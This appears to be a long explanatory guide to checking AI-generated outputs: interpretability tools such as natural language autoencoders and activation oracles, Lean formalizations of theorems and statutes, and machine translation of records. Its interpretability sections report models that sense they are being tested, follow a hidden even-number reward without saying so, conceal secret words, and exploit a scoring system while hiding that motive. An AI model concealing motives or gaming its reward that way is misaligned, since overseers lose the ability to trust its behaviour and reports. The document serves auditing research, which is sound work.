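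Flow-NLA instead adds random noise to the true activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove it. If the noisy version could have come from either north or east, the explanation "north or south" now rules out east, and the verbalizer receives a reward. Lek and colleagues found that the explanations stayed about as useful and had fewer unsupported claims and writing faults. But 61–73% of claims were still unsupported, because the new reward still measures how well an explanation predicts an activation.

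In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded factual accuracy directly. A judge model read the text and several possible continuations, and scored explanations higher for claims that were both specific and correct. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary natural language autoencoder (NLA) invented connections with Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout avoided this error by being less specific, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

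Using the reward only for a short final phase worked better. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate and explanations became only slightly vaguer, though the NLA became less likely to detect concepts researchers had added to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing also had the verbalizer read activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier tokens. This helped when information was stronger at another layer or earlier in the text. For long transcripts, they trained a version that reads the average of up to 256 activations. Averaging makes it easier to find something present across a whole passage, such as an invented record, but can hide something present at only one token.

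Longer training made the NLAs better at some things but worse at conveying when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even as their reconstruction scores kept rising. Someone choosing between two NLAs should therefore test both on the kind of claim they care about, using texts with known answers.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with extra components that make chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A separately trained probe can then check what the verbalizer writes. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the share of stated words that appeared in the text rose from 6% to 44%. A probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't help someone who has to audit a finished model. Its benefit also largely disappears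 within a few hundred steps if later training leaves out the extra components.

### Activation oracles

The explanation from an NLA's verbalizer may leave out what an investigator wants to know. An activation oracle instead answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the model is hiding a secret word. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced the name for a copy of the target model trained to do this.

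An oracle's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on 16 cases in which the target model had already written that it would recommend walking. Given the same activations each time, the oracle was right in 2 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" An oracle's failure to find something is thus uninformative unless the oracle has found it with the same wording in cases where it was known to be present.

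Naming the options also makes guessing easier. An oracle that chose between "walk" and "drive" at random would get at least 11 of the 16 cases right about 10% of the time, and one that always answered "walk" would get all 16 right. The known cases should therefore include both answers. The order of the options can also matter, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked its oracle whether a model was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the results.

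A question can also prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the target model's answer with an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. An NLA is not given a question that could hint at an answer, so its mention of Russian is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian. It can also raise a possibility that nobody would have thought to ask about.

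*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends testing whether an oracle uses the activations at all by giving it activations for identical words taken from different contexts. Its answers should differ where the contexts do.

Oracles give answers without a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to conceal a secret word. When the investigator could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one gave the most accurate results. For free-text answers, the best estimate came from sampling 20 answers, counting how many agreed, and adjusting the result using five known words.

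### Claims about what the model believes

A model's beliefs and intentions, unlike the names in a text, may not appear in the transcript. In one safety test of whether Claude will resort to blackmail, it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In cases where Claude did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, the NLA produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is accurate, Claude's good behaviour in the test may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

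Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations showed signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from activations associated with being tested. The signs generally became rarer or more common as expected.

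The researchers explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation mentioned a test. The percentages are therefore shares of transcripts, not probabilities that Claude believed it was being tested, and explaining more tokens would have raised them. The method also missed clear cases of awareness, since on the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly mentioned its suspicion.

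Šekrst and Geld accept these results as evidence that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but they doubt that anyone has shown it to be a belief. A state that tracked artificial phrasing or a benchmark's format would respond to all three changes in the same way.

An explanation can both identify a state and describe what the state does. For example, it might describe an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If a false account of the state's purpose replaced the second part, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

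Researchers can test the second part by changing the internal state, because a description of what the state does predicts the effect. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it would have made no difference.

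Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a possible belief. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, and steering in a random direction had less effect. Neither "odd" nor "even" was part of the edit, so the result rules out the simplest objection to the rhyme experiment, that steering merely promotes the words in the edited text.

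The experiment shows that the state affected the choice of number. As Šekrst and Geld argue, it is still unclear whether the state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, since all of these might respond in the same way. The distinction doesn't matter for many decisions. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether mentioning rewards changes the model's answers can act on the result without knowing which of these the state was.

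Researchers can also plant a fact in a model and see whether an NLA reveals it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Hidden motives are harder to detect. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. Because the auditor missed the motive at least 85% of the time even with the NLA, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

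To test claims about causes, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, and then one with a wrong answer marked. They then removed the last mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the model's error. A judge tried to work this out from an NLA's explanation. The judge's performance didn't improve after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the NLA helped much. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

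### A procedure for reading one explanation

The steps below are ordered from least to most work. Someone looking for ideas can stop after the third, but someone about to delay a model's release because of one sentence in an explanation should complete them all.

1. Divide the explanation into separate claims, and sort them into claims about the text, claims about what comes next, and claims about what the model believes, intends or is doing.
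2. Check every claim about the text against the transcript, and record the share that is wrong. Šekrst and Geld suggest assuming that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often. Nobody has shown that the two rates match, but this is safer than assuming that the claims nobody can check are the accurate ones. If even the general subject is wrong, discard the explanation.
3. Generate several explanations of the same activation and of the ten or so tokens before it. Keep the themes that recur and treat names, numbers and quotations that appear once as inventions. Recurrence is a reason to continue, not to accept the claim.
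4. Give a strong language model the transcript without the explanation and ask it the same question. If it reaches the same conclusion, cite the passages it relied on instead of the NLA.
5. Change the claim that matters, leave the rest of the explanation alone, and run both versions through the reconstructor, preferably also an independent one. Compare the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase. If the reconstruction hardly moves, the NLA's score does not support the claim, which may still be true.
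6. Write down what the model should do if the claim is right and what it should do if the claim is wrong, before running any experiment. Then change the prompt, as the researchers did with "vodka", or steer the model with the edited explanation. Repeat this many times, with random directions of the same size for comparison. If steering has no effect, try another layer before rejecting the claim.
7. Look for evidence that does not come from the activations, such as training data, tool logs or the model's behaviour on similar prompts.
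8. Report only what the tests established. "A state that differs between tests and real use, and that changes the model's answers when altered" may be justified where "the model knows it is being tested" is not.

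## Checking formal statements and proofs

Lean's kernel can establish almost beyond doubt that a proof proves its formal statement, whereas no test can show that an explanation of a neural activation is completely true. But the kernel can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. A formal proof therefore moves the risk of error from the argument, which may run to millions of lines, to the statement, which often fits on a page.

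### What the proof checker settles

People and AI systems find Lean proofs with many tools, some of which contain bugs. These bugs do little harm, because every tool has to produce a complete chain of elementary steps, and Lean's kernel checks each one. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, writes that the kernel is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. Someone who distrusts the kernel can run a second checker that other people wrote in another programming language. A faulty proof would pass both checkers only if they had matching faults, as with Wheeler's second compiler.

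The kernel also stops some mistranslations, because a mistranslated statement is often false, and a false statement has no proof. The dangerous mistranslations are true statements that differ from the intended one, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of them.

### What a person still has to read

To know what a Lean proof has established, somebody has to read three things:

- **The theorem.** This means every hypothesis and the conclusion, but not the proof.
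- **The definitions.** The reader has to follow each term in the theorem back to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, whose basic definitions many people have already examined and used.
- **The axioms.** These are the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. The command `#print axioms` lists them. Most Lean mathematics uses only three standard ones, and a gap that the writer filled with the placeholder `sorry` also shows up in the list.

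An extra axiom may be a reasonable way to bring in an earlier result that would take too long to formalise, or it may assume the claim being proved. Jason Rute warned on the Lean community's discussion site that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

This is still far less to read than a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes results that OpenAI released in August 2026, for which a reader could examine twelve Lean statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's files listed the statement and axioms for each result and marked the statements as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system had reviewed them. A person who doesn't want to rely on that review would still have to check the twelve translations.

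The reader also has to be sure that the proof establishes the theorem on the page. A long file can redefine a familiar name or symbol thousands of lines before the theorem. The usual remedy is to put the statement in a short separate file that depends only on Mathlib. A program called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people first review each problem statement, and comparator then verifies the solutions.

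### A wrong theorem with a valid proof

Suppose a textbook says that if two positive numbers add up to 1, their product is at most 1/4. An AI system translates this as:

```lean
theorem product_bound (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (h : x + y = 1) : x * y ≤ 1 / 4
```

The first brackets specify what kind of numbers x and y are, the others contain the hypotheses, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The symbol ℕ is wrong. It stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the textbook's statement is about real numbers, which Lean writes as ℝ. Two positive natural numbers add up to at least 2, so no x and y satisfy all the hypotheses. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so Lean accepts a proof of this theorem and would also accept a proof, from the same hypotheses, that x times y is 1,000.

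To expose the fault, replace the conclusion with `False` and try to prove the result:

```lean
example (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (h : x + y = 1) : False := by omega
```

Here `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction at once. In harder mathematics a contradiction may be difficult to find, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses proves that they are. For the version with real numbers, x = y = 1/2 is such an example.

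Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. Every division in Lean has a value, and Mathlib sets the result of dividing by zero to 0. The equation 1/x = −x has no real solution, because multiplying both sides by x gives x² = −1. Lean nevertheless accepts the following theorem, in which ∃ means "there exists":

```lean
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = -x := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

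The proof uses x = 0, which makes both sides 0. Someone who tried a few small values would quickly notice this. Another check is to try to prove a lemma that the mathematician expects to hold. Here, every solution should satisfy x² = −1, but 0 does not. Adding the hypothesis that x is not 0 corrects the translation.

Trying to prove expected lemmas is also the best way to test a new definition. If an AI system defines a prime as a natural number divisible only by 1 and itself, the definition wrongly counts 1 as prime, even though it sounds right. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime would reveal the mistake.

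A third kind of fault makes the theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the example of a standard calculus theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1.) In the correct Lean version, some point x in the set has a value at least as high as that of every point y. If the translator swaps the order of x and y, the theorem becomes that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high, which is true of any function because x can be y itself. The proof of this faulty version never uses continuity, so deleting that hypothesis and finding that the proof still works would reveal the error.

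| Fault in the formal statement | Probe |
|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | Derive `False` from them, or find an example that satisfies them all |
| A convention such as 1/0 = 0 | Try zero, one, the empty set and other small cases |
| A wrong definition | Prove simple lemmas that it should satisfy |
| A trivial theorem | Delete a hypothesis that should be essential and see whether the proof still works |

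AI systems do make such mistakes. One output that Zhang and colleagues examined was a Lean translation of a textbook's claim that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The Lean version is therefore false, and an AI system that found this counterexample could "disprove" the textbook's claim with a valid Lean proof. For an open conjecture, such a proof would look like a discovery.

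None of these probes shows that a theorem has exactly the intended strength. A statement with consistent hypotheses and sensible definitions can still cover only a special case.

### How often the formal statement is wrong

Zhang and colleagues' strict test of meaning required a translation to compile and to score at least 9 out of 10 from two language models, which compared it with the English. Three people then reviewed 59 translations by Aristotle, a mathematical AI system from the company Harmonic. Of the 53 that compiled, the reviewers considered 47 right and 6 wrong. 44 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones had passed the models' check. So 89% of the translations that compiled were right, compared with 96% of those that also passed the check. But with only six wrong translations, it is very uncertain how often wrong ones pass, and the two models may make the same errors.

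As with decompiled programs, compiling means less when an AI agent can revise its output until it compiles. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 54 of the 227 statements, and 9 of those failed the test of meaning. When it could see the compiler's error messages, 203 compiled and 76 of those failed. The number of correct translations also rose, from 45 to 127. A high number of steps was a useful warning sign. Among agents with access to the compiler, 82.9% of translations passed after one or two steps, but only 11.5% did after 19 to 24.

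As translators improve, a judge's rejections are more likely to be false alarms. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of its rejections are real errors if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are if 1% of the translations are wrong. This fits their results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, where almost all the rejections were false alarms.

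In mathematics too, reference translations can be wrong. ProofNet is a widely used set of 371 undergraduate exercises, each with a translation into Lean. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) inspected existing conversions of the set to Lean 4, the current version, found mistakes in 118 entries (31.8%), and published a corrected set. An AI prover tested on the faulty entries could have got credit for an exercise when it had proved something else.

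When a trusted formal version does exist, Lean can help compare it with the translation by trying to prove each statement from the other. The search must be restricted, because any two proved theorems imply each other in ordinary logic. If Lean may use its whole library, it can "derive" Pythagoras' theorem from the fact that 2 is even by proving the theorem without using that fact. Poiroux and colleagues therefore limited the search to proofs that use the other statement. Their method recognised 48.3% of the correct translations in a test set, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that the statements differ.

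The newest systems seem much more accurate on long projects. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in May 2026 Meta published a formalisation of 26 textbooks that was full of errors. In September, Anthropic released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days, and experts judged it a success. By November, Anthropic could repeat the work in 30 hours.

### Round trips for statutes

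Laws and regulations can also be put into formal logic, for example so that software can test whether a self-driving car obeys them. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a round trip on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. It has four steps:

1. A language model translates the English rule into a logical formula.
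2. In a separate request, it translates the formula back into English.
3. In a third request, it translates the new English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The test ends by comparing two formulas, so nobody has to decide how much difference in wording to allow. If the formulas differ, a model labels one step as faulty and revises it, and the test starts again, up to three times.

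Before revision, 45% to 66% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code of law. After revision, 78% to 86% passed. Amrollahi and colleagues then used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation and flag those whose meaning seemed to have changed. It flagged 9% to 24% of the rules that had passed and 14% to 45% of those that had failed.

These percentages imply the following totals for the four combinations of model and legal code:

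| | Passed the solver check | Failed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as changed in meaning | 57 | 23 | 71% |
| Not flagged | 321 | 52 | 86% |

If the flags were always right, passing the check would raise the chance that a rule had kept its meaning only from 82% to 85%. But the flags come from a model that makes mistakes on legal text. Those mistakes make the measured difference smaller, so the check may be somewhat better than this.

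A more basic reason to expect a weak result is that the solver compares only the two formulas, not the original rule. Suppose a rule requires drivers to signal and to yield, and the first formula leaves out yielding. An accurate translation back says only that drivers must signal, and an accurate second formula says the same. The two formulas match, so the rule passes. When the second and third steps are perfect, the check misses every error in the first. A pass is still some evidence of accuracy, probably because rules that are hard to translate tend to cause trouble at every step. The rules that most often could not be repaired had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else.

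As in ordinary back-translation, the most important comparison is therefore between the original English and the English that comes back. Mohammad and Sheikh had software make this comparison for theorems and measured how many errors it caught.

### Provability fingerprints

Mohammad and Sheikh developed their own method for finding true but unintended theorems. It tests a formal statement by what follows from it and what it follows from. A language model reads the English and proposes probes, which are other statements that should stand in a known logical relation to the theorem. If F is the formal statement and P a probe, the system asks Lean two things:

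- Does F imply P?
- Does P imply F?

A statement's provability fingerprint is the pattern of answers over many probes. Both directions are needed because a statement that is too strong implies everything the correct one does, so only the second question can reveal the error. If a statement is too weak, the first question may be the only one that reveals it.

For the theorem about maximum values, one probe might be that the function x² reaches a maximum on the interval from 0 to 1. This follows from the correct version in one step, but it doesn't follow from the version with the swapped order, which is true of every function, including those with no maximum. To choose informative probes, the system makes a damaged copy of the English statement, for example by removing one hypothesis, and asks the model for probes that distinguish the copy from the original.

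To test the method, Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, a set of about 2,100 English statements paired with Lean versions, more than half of which contain planted errors. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly rejected about 3% of the right translations, except for compiling, which rejected 2%:

| Check | Errors caught | Pass rate of wrong translations |
|---|---|---|
| The statement compiles | 11% | 89% |
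| An automatic prover can prove it | 41% | 59% |
| Translating it back into English | 59% | 41% |
| A language model compares it with the English | 63% | 37% |
| Provability fingerprint | 90% | 10% |

The 90% may be too favourable, because rules generated these errors and the method looks for the same kinds of error. But on 384 translations with a language model's own mistakes, it agreed with experts nearly as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The method did worst on errors in the type of an object, such as whole numbers in place of real numbers, catching only 66%. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that a single probe exposes such an error 31% of the time. Eight independent probes should then miss only about 5%, so the probes presumably tend to miss the same statements.

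The method also has a logical weakness. If a proof may use Lean's whole library, a probe that is itself a known theorem follows from every statement, for the reason given above. The fingerprint can distinguish two true theorems only because each search is short (30 seconds) and uses a small set of tools. A stronger prover could make the fingerprint less sensitive unless somebody also restricted what the prover may use. The probes are also AI translations from English, so a misreading of the original could affect both the theorem and its tests. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should read first, not to replace the experts.

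### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had solved number 124 and written the proof in Lean without help. In the Lean community's discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that before everyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct.

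Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but that there were two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The problem concerns sums of powers of several fixed whole numbers. The easier version allows the sums to use 1, the zeroth power of every number, while the harder version excludes it. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and the easier one in two little-known collections from 1997. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

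Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the one on the website. If he was right, any fault was in the website's English wording, and a round trip, a second translator and a careful reader comparing the Lean with the website would all have passed the translation. Only someone who checked the 1996 paper, or who wondered why a problem open for nearly 30 years had such a short proof, would have found the difference.

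### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures in Lean. All the proofs passed the kernel, but people had checked some of the statements much more thoroughly than others.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is the best-documented case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody had to translate the conjecture into Lean for this proof, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Volunteers had put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independently written tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved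 exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and checkers in several programming languages had accepted the exported proof.

This comparison would be worth little if someone had altered the definitions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. People could therefore know that the hypothesis is true without reading the 17 million lines.

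OpenAI's release of 6 October was harder to check because it covered 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company shared Lean versions of many of the proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, or about 156. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The most important statement, about the same function as the Riemann hypothesis, was easy to read because it was nine lines long and used Mathlib's own definition of the function. Specialists could read all of the statements for these 156 or so problems in a reasonable time, but not all of the proofs.

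In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes how OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October and put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI then asked outside experts how to work with mathematicians on the result, and published the prose and Lean versions together. A specialist can therefore compare the two statements, but 杨 names nobody who had done so. The report also covers OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain logical problems. This disproof is also in Lean, and OpenAI invited three specialists to lead the work of verifying and explaining it. Two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis, so they are well placed to judge whether the Lean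 version expresses it.

The Lean statement of local smoothing needs more care than that of the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture is an inequality between two measures of a wave's size for a certain range of exponents, and a translator that got the range wrong could produce a true but weaker theorem. Deriving an expected lemma from the formal statement would be a strong test of it. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction and is much simpler to state. If someone derives Kakeya in Lean from the formal statement of local smoothing, without using any other proof of Kakeya, then that statement is at least strong enough to imply Kakeya.

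A formal theorem can also be correct but narrower than the headline. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations of its motion break down. The official description of the Navier-Stokes prize problem lists four statements, A to D, any of which would settle it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. A fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that an unforced fluid can develop a singularity, though someone who read only the headline might assume it does.

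In early December, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere is also the same in a stricter sense that requires smooth maps between the two. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, so it establishes that at least one counterexample exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many. OpenAI states in its release note that the Lean theorem does not cover this larger result, so anyone who cites it has to rely on the papers.

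### From a formal proof back to prose

Translation in the other direction, from Lean into prose, is becoming more common, because an AI system may now deliver a proof that nobody has explained. Alpöge's proof came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, so somebody has to translate the proof.

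People have done this for shorter proofs. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 and Aristotle into ordinary mathematics to make it more accessible. Human mathematicians at the company Axiom write the explanations that accompany its system's Lean proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). For 17 million lines, an AI system will probably have to write at least the first draft.

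The kernel has not checked any of that prose. The theorem is true even if the summary is wrong, but the summary may contain a false step, or describe a standard argument when the Lean proof uses a different one. Even a paper released with a Lean proof may not describe that proof. For the Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar reports that the main paper and the Lean proof use different methods to show that the space is not an ordinary sphere. The Lean proof confirms that a counterexample exists, but not the paper's argument for it.

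Several of the earlier checks work on such a summary. Software can list every result that a Lean proof depends on, so a reader can check whether the list includes the lemmas cited in the summary. A mathematician who knows Lean can pick lemmas at random and compare them with their descriptions. Someone can also have an AI system translate the summary back into Lean step by step. If the kernel accepts the result, the argument in the summary can be completed into a valid proof, though it may not be the original one. To find out, someone has to compare the steps of the two proofs.

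## Checking translated foreign-language records

Unlike neural activations, most foreign-language records are in languages that people can read, so the obstacle to checking a translation is practical. A lawyer may have no money for a translator, a hospital may need a patient's history within minutes, and an archive may hold more pages than its staff could read. Someone who reads the language could settle almost any doubt about the translation, so cheaper checks are useful mainly for deciding which passages that person should see.

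Some languages have very few readers. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a book of drug recipes by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. The book is about 102,000 words long and had never been translated into English. Specialists still disagree about what some of its ingredients were, so even an expert has no settled answer to check those words against.

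### From handwriting to summary

A record often passes through several programs before anyone reads it in English, and each can add errors. Suppose a man applies for asylum and submits a handwritten letter from his sister, which includes these two sentences:

> El martes 7 de marzo de 2023 el juez dictó sentencia. Mi hermano no firmó la confesión.

An accurate translation is "On Tuesday 7 March 2023 the judge gave judgment. My brother did not sign the confession." The official might instead receive the last line of this table:

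| Stage | Result | New fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | An image of the letter | The top stroke of the 7 hardly shows |
| Transcription | El martes 1 de marzo de 2023 el juez dictó sentencia. Mi hermano no firmó la confesión. | The 7 has become a 1 |
| Translation | On Tuesday 1 March 2023 the judge passed sentence. My brother signed the confession. | "Gave judgment" has become "passed sentence", and "did not" is missing |
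| Summary | The applicant signed a confession and received his sentence on 1 March 2023. | The weekday is missing |

"Dictó sentencia" means that a judge issued a ruling, which may have been an acquittal. Translating it as "passed sentence" implies that the defendant was convicted. The official reading the translation would think that the man had confessed to a crime and been punished, but the letter supports neither conclusion.

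Each stage also hides evidence of earlier errors. Anyone looking at the scan can see that the figure is faint, but the transcript shows a 1 as clear as every other character. The translation still includes a weekday that doesn't match the date, since 1 March 2023 was a Wednesday, but the summary leaves the weekday out.

Recordings have the same problem. In 2025, WMT, the annual machine-translation competition, included speech from online videos and gave entrants an automatic transcript of each video. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because of errors in the transcripts. For Czech videos, the human translators first corrected the transcript against the video. Anyone checking a record should likewise start from the scan or recording, because a translation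 can accurately reproduce a transcript's errors.

Ancient texts have been copied and edited many more times. The standard edition of Galen's drug book dates from 1827 and contains errors. Zainaldin and colleagues suspected that some numbers in one passage were wrong in the Greek itself.

### Errors that change decisions

The most harmful errors are often in short words. In the Pashto speaker's asylum case, the tool changed only a pronoun. Ariel Koren's organisation has seen many similar errors in US asylum applications. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) lists names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. The Spanish name "Abril", for example, can become a month because it is also the Spanish word for April. If the translation is then missing a person who appears in the interview notes, an official may conclude that the applicant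 has changed the story.

Titles and family terms are hard to translate because languages divide them up differently. A reporter told PBS that translation tools struggled with military ranks in Pashto and Dari, two languages of Afghanistan. Many Afghan applicants had worked with US forces, and their claim to be in danger may depend on what they did there. Turkish has one word for a mother's brother and another for a father's brother, both "uncle" in English. Ignoring the difference does no harm in most letters, but it could leave out the decisive fact in an inheritance dispute.

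Classical Chinese often omits the subject of a sentence, so an English translator must work out who is acting and supply the subject. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) lists eight kinds of error that specialists had encountered in their own research. These include missing subjects and objects, and pronouns that refer to the wrong person, such as "I" in place of "he". In another example, the translation changes a crow in a proverb to a pigeon. That error would mislead someone studying proverbs, but a wrong pronoun could mislead any reader about who did what.

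In the Kansas traffic stop described in the first section, Google Translate turned "search the car" into "find the car". A federal judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented to the search and excluded the drugs the police had found.

*INVAR-Agri* cites earlier work in which simple automated rules found errors in numbers and units with high precision, and a test in which a strong automatic evaluator did not detect that negations had been removed or words replaced by their opposites. A checker with little time should therefore use the source to check every "not" that matters and who did what to whom, and leave most of the figures to software.

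### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The best systems now rival professional translators in many widely used languages. At WMT in 2025, people scored translations from 0 to 100 for most of 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 and equalled or beat the human translation in 10 of those. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group for only six. The scores may partly reflect the annotators' taste in style, so the human translations did not necessarily contain more serious errors.

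Results were much worse for some smaller languages. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini, the best system, scored 77.6. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. Many systems instead wrote Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Because even the human translation scored below 10, it is hard to know how much of the problem lies with the translations and how much with the scoring.

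All 16 language pairs had English, Czech or Japanese as the source, and none had English as the target. Someone reading foreign records in English needs translation into English, which models write more reliably, but they still have to interpret the source correctly. A system that handles Maasai poorly could turn a Maasai letter into excellent English with the wrong content, and the poor quality would be harder to see than in a translation out of English.

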